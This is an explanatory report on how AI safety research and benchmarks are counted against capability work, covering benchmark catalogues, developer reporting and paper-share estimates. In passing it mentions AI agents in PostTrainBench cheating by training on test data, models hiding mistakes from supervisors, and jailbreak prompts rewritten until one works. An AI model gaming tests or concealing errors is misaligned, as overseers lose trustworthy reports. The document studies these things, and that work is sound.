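# Counting AI safety benchmarks and safety research funding against capability work

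## What is counted, and what a share can show

Counts of AI safety work are estimates of how much research, testing and money goes towards preventing harm from AI systems, and how that compares with what goes towards making the systems more capable. People make these estimates by sorting research papers, cataloguing published tests, and adding up grants, salaries or government budgets. The results can seem to conflict. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific research, reports that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research articles in data through 2023. A separate tally of papers at leading machine-learning conferences came to 8.3% for 2026.

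Both figures can be correct. ETO searched a very large scholarly literature and defined safety research broadly. The conference tally used a stricter definition and covered more recent papers from a few selective venues. The stricter definition by itself should have lowered the conference figure, so the difference in venues and years presumably explains most of the gap.

### The things people count

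A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Some scholars use a stricter definition. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as test data plus a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way of comparing methods, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) also requires community adoption. A test that only its makers run does not meet this requirement, so a catalogue of all published tests will be longer than a catalogue of benchmarks in the stricter sense.

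A higher score on a capability benchmark means that the model does more tasks or harder ones. An example is a set of school arithmetic problems, scored by the percentage of right answers. A safety benchmark is one that its makers say measures harm, misuse, misbehaviour or resistance to any of these. It might consist of several hundred requests for help with scams and harassment, scored by how often the model refuses.

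*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, distinguishes capability benchmarks, which describe how well a model performs, from safety benchmarks, which involve a judgement about what would be harmful. The paper compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with the much later GPT-5. GPT-5 is plainly more coherent and knowledgeable, but it may do worse on safety because it can produce harmful material, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 could not.

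The definition of a safety benchmark depends on what its makers claim, so a count of safety benchmarks partly reflects those claims. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) notes that people often treat work from safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety-relevant by default.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as write an email that tricks office workers into giving up their passwords. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the abilities of concern, including hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research itself and unconstrained autonomy. A high score means a more capable model, as it does on a capability benchmark, but people run the test for safety reasons. These evaluations are among many borderline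 cases that could be counted as either safety or capability work.

Evaluations also include more than benchmarks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. A count of benchmarks alone therefore misses evaluations such as red-teaming, where people search for ways to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

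Safety research has two definitions in common use:

- The broad definition covers work on making AI systems function as intended with few side effects, including robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability and bias.
- The narrow definition covers work on misalignment (AI systems acting against human intentions), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems.

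ETO uses the broad definition, while *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses the narrow one. If a researcher studies whether a bank's credit-scoring program turns down applicants of one race too often, ETO would count the study as safety research, but Silva and Oduro would classify it as ethics. A study of whether a model hides its mistakes from the people supervising it would count as safety under either definition. There is no authoritative definition, as ETO acknowledges, and it asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. Silva and Oduro call their definitions their main design decision.

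### The parts of a count

Every count of this kind has a collection of items, a rule for sorting them, a numerator and a denominator. All four are easy to identify in ETO's count of articles.

The collection consists of AI articles in the Merged Academic Corpus database that have English titles and abstracts. It excludes articles that appeared only in Chinese and research that was never made public.

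The sorting rule began as a written definition, which analysts applied by hand to a sample of articles and revised over several rounds. ETO then wrote keyword rules and other shortcuts and kept those that agreed well enough with the analysts' labels. It used these to roughly label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the result, and ran the classifier on the full collection. The classifier sometimes labels an article as safety research when it isn't.

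The numerator is the number of articles that the classifier selected, about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The denominator is all AI articles in the same collection over the same period. ETO's 2% share implies a denominator of roughly two million.

People who disagree about the result tend to argue over what counts as safety work, because that definition is politically contested. The denominator deserves as much suspicion. A hospital team that uses an off-the-shelf program to read X-rays may well publish an article that counts as AI research. The article adds nothing to safety research and little or nothing to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it lowers the safety share.

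### Share and ratio

Write S for the number of safety items in a collection, C for the number of capability items, and O for items that are neither, such as the X-ray study. Two different numbers then go by the name of "safety's proportion":

safety share = S / (S + C + O)

safety-to-capability ratio = S / C

Three invented collections of papers show how far apart they can be.

| Collection | Safety (S) | Capability (C) | Neither (O) | Safety share | Safety-to-capability ratio |
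|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 450 | 500 | 5% | 11.1% |
| B | 50 | 900 | 50 | 5% | 5.6% |
| C | 50 | 450 | 1,500 | 2.5% | 11.1% |

Collections A and B have the same safety share, but B has twice as many capability papers for each safety paper. Collection C has the same number of safety and capability papers as A, but its safety share is half as large because hospitals have published another thousand X-ray studies.

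If a collection contains any safety items, the ratio of safety to capability items is larger than the safety share, because the ratio's denominator leaves out both the safety items and the "neither" items. In collection A, where 5% of papers are about safety, there are nine capability papers for every safety paper, rather than the twenty a reader might infer from the share.

A safety-to-capability ratio also needs a rule that defines capability work, and many counts don't have one. Silva and Oduro sorted papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. Their general class includes work on performance and efficiency, but also learning theory, scientific applications, linguistic analysis and datasets. Their figures are enough to calculate safety's share of the papers, but calculating the ratio would require separating capability work from the rest of the general class.

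For funding, writers usually compare a sum for safety with a sum for capability, such as what companies spend on data centres. The result is a ratio, even when they call it a share. The share "one dollar in a thousand" and the ratio "one dollar for every thousand" are nearly equal when safety spending is tiny and the capability sum covers all other spending. If the capability sum covers only some of that other spending, the two phrases can mean quite different things.

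### Stock and flow

A stock is everything that exists at a given date, and a flow is what people add in a given period, usually a year. Silva and Oduro's data contain both. They found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 (3.1%) from 2020 to 2025, and 1,282 among 20,160 (6.4%) in 2025 alone. Both counts come from the same set of papers and use the same labels. The six-year figure describes an accumulated literature, most of it written when few people at these conferences worked on safety, while the one-year figure is closer to what researchers do now. A writer who wants to say that the field neglects safety today should use the one-year figure, even though the six-year figure would support the claim more strongly.

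Catalogues of benchmarks normally count the stock of tests published so far, so a test from 2019 that no developer has run for years is listed alongside one from last month. Such a catalogue can show which harms people have tried to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much testing goes on.

Grants cause a similar confusion. If a foundation announces $10 million over five years, a list of announcements will show $10 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, while the recipient's budget may show $2 million a year. Comparing the announced sum with a company's annual spending would overstate the grant's annual value fivefold.

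### Outputs and inputs

Papers and benchmarks are outputs of research, while money, staff and computing power are inputs. A 2% share of articles would mean that safety receives 2% of the resources only if safety papers and other papers used the same amount of resources on average. People easily overlook this condition and treat a share of outputs as a share of inputs.

Collection A has 50 safety papers out of 1,000. If the other papers each cost ten times as much as a safety paper, perhaps because they involve training large models, safety receives about 0.5% of the money. If the safety papers each cost ten times as much as the others, safety receives about 34%. The factor of ten is invented, but computing costs vary enormously between projects, and a count of papers doesn't measure them.

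Some inputs also produce no output that outsiders can count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) surveys published papers, so it excludes unpublished research and research that companies share in other forms. This omission may not be random, because some safety work also makes models more capable, and companies have a commercial reason to keep that work from competitors. A count of papers could therefore understate the safety work of the companies with the most to hide from competitors, though it could understate their capability work by more.

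Equal counts can represent unequal effort, even among items of the same type. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 186 use fixed data prepared in advance and 143 rely on exchanges of one prompt and one reply. A few take much more work to maintain because they use new data from current news or repeated rounds of human evaluation. Each of these adds one to the total, the same as a benchmark that a graduate student put together in a few weeks.

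Items can be weighted instead of counted equally, though any weighting involves a judgment. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so counting citations instead of articles would raise safety's share from about 2% to about 3.5%. But citations measure attention from other researchers, not what the work cost or whether it made any system safer.

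### Who uses the counts

People usually make these counts to argue that safety work gets too little money. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023, later published in *Science*) cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

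Their demand is about funding, but their evidence is a count of papers. The estimate still supports the view that safety gets well under a third of the money, at least in published research. For 3% of papers to represent a third of the money, the average safety paper would have to cost about sixteen times as much as the average paper on anything else, which seems unlikely across the whole of AI research. A small share does not by itself prove underinvestment, so the claim that a third is the right amount needs a separate argument.

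Journalists have used the figures in much the same way. In April 2024, Semafor covered an earlier version of the Georgetown count under a headline about how little research there was despite the "AI safety hype". The article mentioned that the researchers had chosen the broader definition. A narrower one would probably have given a smaller number for the same articles, which if anything strengthens the complaint.

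Bengio, Hinton and colleagues list tests for dangerous capabilities among the problems that their proposed third of the budget should pay for, because existing tests can sometimes reveal such a capability but cannot reliably rule it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes the same criticism of current tests and adds that better ones may be critical within months. Developers do much of this testing themselves before they release a model, so conference proceedings are a bad place to look for it. Silva and Oduro's finding that only 11 of their 2,182 safety papers were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations is therefore only weak evidence that such work is neglected.

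Silva and Oduro argue that the rise of safety research has drawn attention away from racial discrimination and other harms that AI systems already cause. In their data, safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Safety looks like the larger and faster-growing field when compared with ethics research, but ETO compared it with all AI research and found that it was a very small share.

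## How many safety and capability benchmarks exist, and which ones developers report

Nobody has a complete list of AI safety benchmarks. Three reviews list 144, 195 and 210, but these totals are not estimates of the same thing, because the reviewers searched in different places, included different kinds of test and stopped for different reasons. The number of capability benchmarks is even less certain, and none of the collections that cover both types gives a reliable ratio of one to the other.

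There is better evidence about which benchmarks developers report than about how many exist. When developers release a model, they report far more results on well-known capability benchmarks than on well-known safety benchmarks. They also run their own safety tests, which such comparisons leave out.

### Three catalogues of safety benchmarks

Making a catalogue involves searching for candidates, deciding which of them qualify, and coding them, which means recording the same facts about each one.

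*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 144 open datasets for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In January 2024 the team posted a list of 44 datasets they already knew of on a website and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit. Other researchers suggested 51 more. The team found another 49 by following the references in the papers behind these 95 datasets, then the references in whatever that search turned up. Two authors checked each candidate.

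Röttger and colleagues rejected a keyword search because searching for "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returns thousands of results and still misses relevant work, such as bias tests whose authors never use the word "safety". Following references also misses work, because it only reaches what somebody has cited. Röttger and colleagues say they have probably missed some datasets.

Their inclusion rule defines safety broadly, covering datasets on social bias, toxic language, harmful advice, moral values, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). A dataset must also consist of text, be free to download, and have appeared before 17 December 2024. The rule excludes tests of image models and code-writing models, tests of general ability, and most tests of factual accuracy.

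Röttger and colleagues list 144 datasets, not all of which are benchmarks. Of these, 112 are intended only for evaluation, while six of the others contain examples of good conversations for training models. Röttger and colleagues also sorted all 144 by main purpose, which for 33 of them is evaluating social bias. The narrow definition of safety would exclude at least those 33, leaving at most 111.

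*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2026. The most careful part is the coding, which records the usual facts about each benchmark and how its makers define every score they report, with the formula where possible. The paper has much less on how Solanke found the benchmarks or decided which ones qualified.

Some entries are surprising, such as SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and a benchmark of financial intelligence. Röttger and colleagues' rule would exclude SimpleQA and presumably the financial benchmark. Another entry, PostTrainBench, tests whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of training a model by themselves. Its inclusion is easier to justify because doing AI research is one of the abilities that safety researchers worry about, and its makers also recorded how the agents cheated, for example by training on the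 test data.

Yu and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of preprints and papers from conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI fairness for "benchmark" together with any of a dozen terms such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "adversarial". They then read the abstracts to check that each paper introduced a safety benchmark. They counted any attempt to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety, and did not limit the search to language models.

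Yu and colleagues coded benchmarks in batches until new batches showed them nothing new about how people design these tests. They reached that point after 160 benchmarks and coded another 50 to make sure, for a total of 210. This is a normal way to end a qualitative study, but it means that the total reflects how much coding they thought they needed, not how many benchmarks their search found.

They also sorted the 210 by how well people already understood the risk:

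- 170 test for known risks that the designers defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts.
- 33 look for new examples of a familiar risk, for instance by automatically rewriting jailbreak prompts until one works.
- 5 cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers rarely consider, such as failures on data unlike the training data.
- 2 can reveal risks that nobody had anticipated.

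The first group makes up 81% of the total. That percentage can't be applied to all safety benchmarks, because coding until nothing new appears does not produce a representative sample. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their counts as rough trends. Still, a better sample would be unlikely to reverse an imbalance as large as 170 to 2.

### Why the catalogues disagree about the trend

Differences in scope explain most of the disagreement over totals, but the opposite trends in two of the catalogues are harder to explain. Röttger and colleagues found 17 datasets from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024, and they expected 2025 to set another record. Solanke's count peaks at 57 in 2023, falls by 18% to about 47 in 2024, and drops more steeply in 2025. Solanke takes this as a sign that researchers are moving from producing benchmarks to refining existing ones.

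But the decline could easily come from the search.

 

Röttger and colleagues found more items from 2024 than Solanke did, even though their inclusion rule was narrower in most respects, so Solanke's catalogue is probably missing many. Recent benchmarks are also harder to find than those widely cited since 2023. Silva and Oduro found a steep rise in safety papers in 2025, which suggests that researchers were not losing interest in making safety tests.

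The other catalogue offers some support for Solanke's view, though. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their data from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. The number with entirely original data therefore fell from 33 to 25 while the total rose. Whether the number of new safety tests grew or shrank in 2024 depends on whether a recombination of old prompts counts as a new test.

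### Counting only maintained benchmarks

All three totals include benchmarks that nobody maintains. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale, which leaves at most 58 with active code. On Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models, Solanke classes only 96 of the copies of the benchmarks' data as stale.

Some scholars use a stricter definition, which requires that other researchers have adopted the benchmark. Solanke puts only 7 of the 195 in the "Popular" tier, for benchmarks that have become community standards or have attracted many citations. The total from this catalogue can therefore be 195, 58 or 7, depending on the test used.

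The figure of 58 may be too harsh, because a fixed list of questions can work well for years without updates to its repository. A lack of updates matters more when a test depends on software that other people keep changing, or when its questions have leaked into the training data for new models.

Other people may also maintain a working copy of a benchmark. *Inspect*, free evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), comes with over 200 ready-to-run evaluations. Arcadia Impact, which helps maintain the collection, reports that the work has grown steadily as more people use it and contribute to it. A benchmark may still work there after its original authors have moved on, so counting only original repositories would misclassify it as abandoned.

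### Estimating what the catalogues miss

If two catalogues cover the same kind of benchmark, their overlap gives an estimate of how many exist in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what fraction of the next catch has a mark. For catalogues the formula is

N = n1 × n2 / overlap

where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the catalogues, the overlap is the number of benchmarks in both, and N is the estimated total.

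In an invented example, catalogue X lists 120 benchmarks, catalogue Y lists 180, and 40 appear in both. Y therefore contains a third of the benchmarks in X. If benchmarks in X were no more or less likely than others to be in Y, Y should contain about a third of all benchmarks, so the total would be about 540. The two catalogues list 260 different benchmarks between them, so about 280 are missing from both.

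Now suppose that the makers of Y copy 50 entries from X that they had missed. Y grows to 230 and the overlap to 90, so the formula gives a total of about 307. The catalogues still list 260 different benchmarks between them, but the estimated number missing from both drops from 280 to 47, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

Fame also makes the estimate too low, even without copying, because cataloguers all find the famous benchmarks and tend to miss the same obscure ones. Different inclusion rules have the opposite effect. *SafetyPrompts* excludes even well-known tests for image models, so comparing it with a catalogue that accepts them would make the overlap too small and N too large. Anyone using the formula would have to remove the items that either rule excludes.

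Matching entries by name is also risky. The SafetyPrompts entry in Solanke's catalogue is a 2023 dataset for testing Chinese language models and is unrelated to the catalogue of the same name.

### The search for a ratio

*RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection that could be used to compare the number of safety and capability benchmarks. It gathered 13,427 benchmark papers to build data for studying the inner workings of language models. It extracted what each paper claimed to measure, merged the results into 9,576 concepts, and grouped these into 182 categories and 13 families. "Safety & robustness" is fourth in its list of the largest families, after multimodal grounding (connecting text with images and other media), reasoning, and coding.

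If that list is in order of size, safety and robustness make up at most a quarter of the collection, because three other families are at least as large. We can't infer a useful minimum from the ranking.

The labels are also a problem. One of the 182 categories is "clinical evidence grounding and safety", and Li and colleagues' example is an exam question about blood flow in the lungs. Most people would call that a test of medical knowledge, though a doctor who gets it wrong might well harm a patient.

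Dividing the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review by these 13,427 papers does not give a valid estimate of safety's share of benchmarks. The review team stopped coding at 210, and the 13,427 papers come from a different search with different rules. The result, 1.6%, is close to ETO's 2% for research articles, but that similarity is not evidence that the 1.6% is right.

Smaller collections don't solve the problem:

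- *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) covers 283 benchmarks in three groups: general capabilities, specialist domains, and particular targets. None of these groups corresponds to safety, so their sizes would not give a ratio.
- UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, the repository behind the ready-made evaluations in Inspect, has a category for safeguards, which includes a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs when someone pressures them to lie. But Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, describes the whole repository as evaluations for safety research, including those on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Sorting by purpose would make every item a safety item, while sorting by content would make many of them capability benchmarks.
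- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a benchmarking hub to show how capabilities are changing. A low proportion of safety tests there would reflect what the hub is for.

None of these supports a sound ratio, but getting one would not be especially hard. Someone could draw 500 papers at random from a collection like Li and colleagues' and sort them by hand into safety, capability and neither, with a separate label for dangerous-capability evaluations. If the true safety share were around 5%, the estimate would normally be within about two percentage points of it.

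### What developers report

Counting the benchmarks that developers report is useful because most published benchmarks have little influence on how developers present their models. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts them for seven prominent models, with one table for nine capability benchmarks and another for nine responsible-AI benchmarks. The responsible-AI category includes fairness and factual accuracy as well as safety and security.

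The capability benchmarks are MMLU and its variants, GPQA, AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified, MMMU, ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath, τ²-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They cover academic knowledge, mathematics, programming, puzzles and the use of software tools.

The responsible-AI benchmarks are more varied. BBQ tests for social bias, for example by describing a young person and an old person and asking which works in tech. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Toxic WildChat test how models respond to harmful or toxic requests. SimpleQA tests factual accuracy. The other four are closer to dangerous-capability evaluations. Cybench tests hacking, WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test manipulation.

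The number of benchmarks with a reported result for each model is as follows.

| Model | Capability benchmarks (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Developers reported about seven times as many capability results as responsible-AI results. Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for three of the five responsible-AI results, and GPT-5.2 is the only model with a result on StrongREJECT.

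The size of the gap depends on how one summarises it. Six of the seven models have at least one capability result and three have at least one responsible-AI result, so the ratio by this count is two to one.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the comparison. Stanford HAI describes several of the capability benchmarks as a shared standard, so developers would be expected to report them. Several of the capability tests are also recent, whereas BBQ dates from 2021 and most of the other responsible-AI tests from 2024. MakeMePay comes from OpenAI's own collection of evaluations, and its competitors may not want to report their results on it. A different set of nine safety tests might have filled more of the second table, but only a very favourable choice would close a gap of 36 to 5.

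The table may also be missing a result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked which of the 56 benchmarks in its sample appeared in eleven recent model releases, and it lists a WMDP result for Grok 4.1, where Stanford HAI's table has an empty cell. Perhaps the two teams looked at different documents. Filling the cell would raise the responsible-AI total from five to six, which makes little difference to the comparison.

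Eight of those eleven releases include a result on MMLU or a variant of it, and only three include one on BBQ. GPT-5 is among those three, but GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later, is not. A table with one model from each company can therefore misrepresent what that company usually reports.

Röttger and colleagues examined which open safety datasets developers used. They read what developers had published about the 29 model releases behind the 50 highest-ranked entries on a popular chatbot leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported some numerical safety result for 16 of the 29 releases and used at least one open safety dataset for 13.

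Across the 29 releases, developers used only 14 open safety datasets, and six of those appeared just once. The most common were TruthfulQA (eight releases), which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ (six). Developers often presented TruthfulQA as a capability test, with some basis, since scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

Developers used 14 of the 144 datasets in the catalogue, though this comparison is slightly unfair because some of the datasets came out after the models did. But age does not explain much of why developers used so few. The five most popular datasets all date from 2020 or 2022, and two of them ask models to complete snippets of text, a format that suits older models better than modern chatbots.

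### What an empty cell means

An empty cell in Stanford HAI's table means that the researchers found no published result from the developer on that benchmark. The developer may still have tested for the same harm with its own prompts and described the results in a system card, its published report on a model. Stanford HAI acknowledges this but objects that companies rarely disclose such work in a form that lets outsiders compare models.

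For example, Gemini 3's column in the responsible-AI table is empty, but Google did do safety testing. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a report on Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

Private testing was already common in 2024. Röttger and colleagues found safety results for 16 releases, 11 of which involved private, undisclosed test data. All the reported safety results for Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3 came from such data. In a table like Stanford HAI's, these three would look the same as a model that nobody had tested.

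Developers can design private tests around their own products, and a model is less likely to have seen the questions during training. But outsiders can't tell whether the questions were hard, or whether the company left out the tests on which its model did badly. A refusal rate of 99% on undisclosed prompts is therefore little help in comparing the model with a competitor's.

The table also leaves out third-party tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts? (2025)* examined 248 sources that reported evaluations of models' social impacts after release. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, and 17 came from developers writing solely about their own models. Some models in Stanford HAI's table may therefore have public safety results from third parties.

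Developers may still be neglecting safety evaluation. For 13 of the 29 releases that Röttger and colleagues studied, the developers reported no safety evaluation of any kind, public or private. Some may have run tests without reporting them, but a company with good safety results has good reason to publish them. The missing results are therefore strong evidence that developers lack a common practice for reporting safety, but much weaker evidence about how much they test.

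### Scarcity or fragmentation

Solanke argues that researchers have plenty of safety benchmarks but don't agree on what the scores mean, so the main problem is fragmentation rather than scarcity. People who cite the empty cells, by contrast, usually mean that there is too little safety testing.

The best evidence for this is that scores with the same name can measure different things. In one benchmark, a "safety score" records whether a model withholds forbidden information. In another, it measures how well the model adapts its answers to individual students, and in a third, it is a weighted score for medical safety. Refusal rates can be even more confusing, because a model that refused every request would get the best score on benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and the worst on those that penalise refusing harmless ones.

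NESSiE, one of the benchmarks in the catalogue, gives models pairs of tasks. To pass, a model must withhold a piece of information in one task and provide it in the other, so a model that always refuses or always complies fails.

Solanke gives many such examples but has not counted how often scores with the same name differ across the catalogue, and says a full count would strengthen the case. The examples show that the problem exists, but not how much of the field it affects.

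Fragmentation would also explain Stanford HAI's table well. If all seven developers agreed to report StrongREJECT, they would fill six more cells without anyone creating a new benchmark. Reporting results on the open datasets they have ignored would likewise fill gaps. Where a suitable test already exists, paying researchers to make another, as some funders do, is unlikely to help much.

But some kinds of test are scarce despite the large total. Yu and colleagues found 170 benchmarks for risks defined in advance and only two that could reveal unforeseen ones. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 datasets they reviewed were only in English and very few contained natural conversations between people and models. Agreement on common scores would make the existing tests more useful, but someone would still have to build the missing ones.

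## Safety's share of AI research papers

Four teams have estimated the share of AI research that is about safety, and their figures range from about 2% to 8.3%. The figures differ mostly because the teams covered different years. Where the years overlap, counts using the narrow definition of safety give a lower share than ETO's broad count.

### ETO's count of the whole literature

ETO starts from a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles in all subjects, combined from five sources that include the preprint server arXiv and the large research index OpenAlex. Software removes duplicates, so a paper that appears first as a preprint and later at a conference should count once.

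ETO's *Documentation* says it finds AI articles using models trained to predict arXiv subject tags from titles and abstracts. Authors choose these tags for their papers, and editors correct them where necessary. ETO ran the models on every article from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract. Articles the models tag as robotics, computer vision or language processing also count as AI, so an article about a fruit-picking robot arm is included in the denominator of safety's share.

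A second classifier searches these AI articles for safety research. ETO's broad definition includes monitoring and even research on AI systems that can coordinate with people, but it excludes research agendas, most work on privacy, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, and indirect effects such as AI destabilising certain kinds of government. It also excludes most policy research, although Silva and Oduro's narrow definition includes policy and governance. For example, an article on how two countries could verify a treaty on dangerous AI probably wouldn't meet ETO's definition.

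ETO's staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand. ETO added 15,000 unlabeled AI articles and wrote 83 rules to guess labels automatically. Of these rules, 69 were based on particular words or patterns in the title, abstract or venue, or on particular publication years. The other 14 were based on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept a rule only if it was right at least 74% of the time on a sample that staff had labeled.

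Suppose an article is called "Robust recognition of road signs under adversarial noise", and its abstract reports a record benchmark score. One rule labels the article as safety research because of the word "robust", and another does so because of the word "adversarial". A third labels it as not safety research because of the record score. Software combines these labels into a single provisional label. In the sample that ETO used to develop the rules, an average of about five rules labeled each article, and the labels conflicted for about a tenth of the articles.

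ETO trained a classifier on these provisional labels. In testing, staff had also selected about 73% of the articles that the classifier selected as safety research.

Some of ETO's rules for labeling articles as safety research used publication years. If a recent date made an article more likely to get the label, some of the growth ETO measured would come from its own rules. ETO doesn't say how many rules used dates or how much influence they had. These rules seem unlikely to account for most of a fourfold rise, but they make the exact growth rate less reliable.

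ETO counted about 45,000 AI safety articles for 2018 to 2023, a 2% share of AI research, and reports growth of 312% for that period. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022 and reported about 30,000 articles, 315% growth and the same 2% share. Part of the increase from 30,000 to 45,000 probably comes from articles added late, because ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years can be materially incomplete.

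The centre that runs ETO has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor, and the foundation's main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. ETO did not use the narrow definition, which would have made the field look more neglected. That choice is evidence against any suspicion that the funding biased its count.

### Why the American count fell

In 2026 ETO updated its Research Almanac, the website where it publishes these counts, to cover 2019 to 2024. The new edition lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, down from about 13,500 (30% of 45,000) in the previous edition. The drop is odd because the new period replaces 2018 with 2024, and ETO's own table shows American safety research growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

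The safety classifier is probably not the cause, because ETO's log of major changes lists no changes to it. But the collection lost roughly 7% of its publications when ETO removed Web of Science, a commercial index, according to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO also built new software to identify each author's organisation and country, and warned that this would lower some counts.

Losing 7% of publications would only bring 13,500 down to about 12,600, and the more recent year would add to that, so the loss can't explain the whole fall. The worldwide total also rose. American articles make up 21% of the new total, so it must be about 56,000. Most of the missing American articles are probably still in the collection, without the American label. The list of leading organisations also changed a lot, even though the two editions share five of their six years. Carnegie Mellon University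 replaced Google in first place in the later edition, followed by two Chinese institutions.

The change in affiliations affects comparisons between countries but not the worldwide share. ETO hasn't given a new worldwide share for safety, including in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, but it can be worked out from ETO's tables. They list 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors (25% of the total) and 261,681 with American authors (14%). Both figures imply a total of around 1.85 million AI articles. Dividing the 56,000 safety articles by this total gives a safety share of about 3%.

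The change from 2% to 3% between editions doesn't show that the share rose. Taken literally, the older figures imply about 2.25 million AI articles, which is more than the new total for a later period, even though AI research was growing. Either the old "about 2%" was closer to 2.5%, or ETO now counts fewer articles as AI, or both.

The same tables give a safety share of 4.5% for American AI articles and 1.5% for Chinese ones. Semafor, citing the first edition, reported 5% and 1% for papers from 2017 to 2021. The American share is higher in both datasets, although ETO's coverage of Chinese journals is incomplete.

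### How the share stays flat while the number of papers quadruples

Growth of 312% means that for every 100 safety articles in 2018 there were 412 in 2023. ETO explains the flat share by noting that AI research as a whole was also growing. This is part of the explanation, but AI research would also have had to quadruple for the yearly share to stay the same, and it seems to have grown much less. Among the ten countries with the most AI articles, India had the fastest growth from 2019 to 2024, at 212%. China's output grew by 119% and the United States' by 35%.

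Much of the rest comes from averaging, since the 2% covers six years together. If safety articles grew at a steady rate from 3,300 in 2018 to 13,600 in 2023, they would total about 45,000 and have grown by 312%. If AI articles also doubled over that period, from 258,000 to 516,000, safety's yearly share would have doubled from 1.3% to 2.6%, but its share over all six years would be 2%. A new edition replaces only one of the six years, so the average changes slowly, and rounding to a whole percentage hides small changes.

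Nine countries are among the top producers of both safety articles and AI articles, and in all nine, safety grew faster than AI research overall. In Japan, for example, safety articles grew by 130% and AI articles by 14%. But a growing part of the world's AI research comes from China and India, where safety's share is well below the American one. This further holds down the worldwide share, which can therefore rise more slowly than the share within most of the countries.

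Ethics research at conferences is a real example of this effect. Silva and Oduro found 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, nearly four times as many. The ten conferences they studied nearly tripled in size over the same years, so the share of ethics papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%.

Yearly shares would avoid the problem. Anyone with some programming skill could calculate them from the labels ETO's classifiers produced, which ETO has published as an add-on to OpenAlex and describes in its *Documentation* for that dataset.

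AI research from 2019 to 2024 includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about a tenth of the total. If hardly any of them are about safety, excluding them would raise safety's share from about 3.0% to 3.4%. Safety would compare much less favorably with research on large language models, which grew by 886% over the same period, while safety research grew by 365% or less in nine of the ten leading countries.

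### The tally of three conferences

The 8.3% figure comes from a tally of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explainability, and general capabilities. The safety class uses the narrow definition, so a method for explaining a bank's loan decisions would normally go in another class.

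The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety research, or 4.2% of all the papers from 2019 to 2026. The share was 0.3% in 2019 and had reached 1.5% by 2023. It then rose to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

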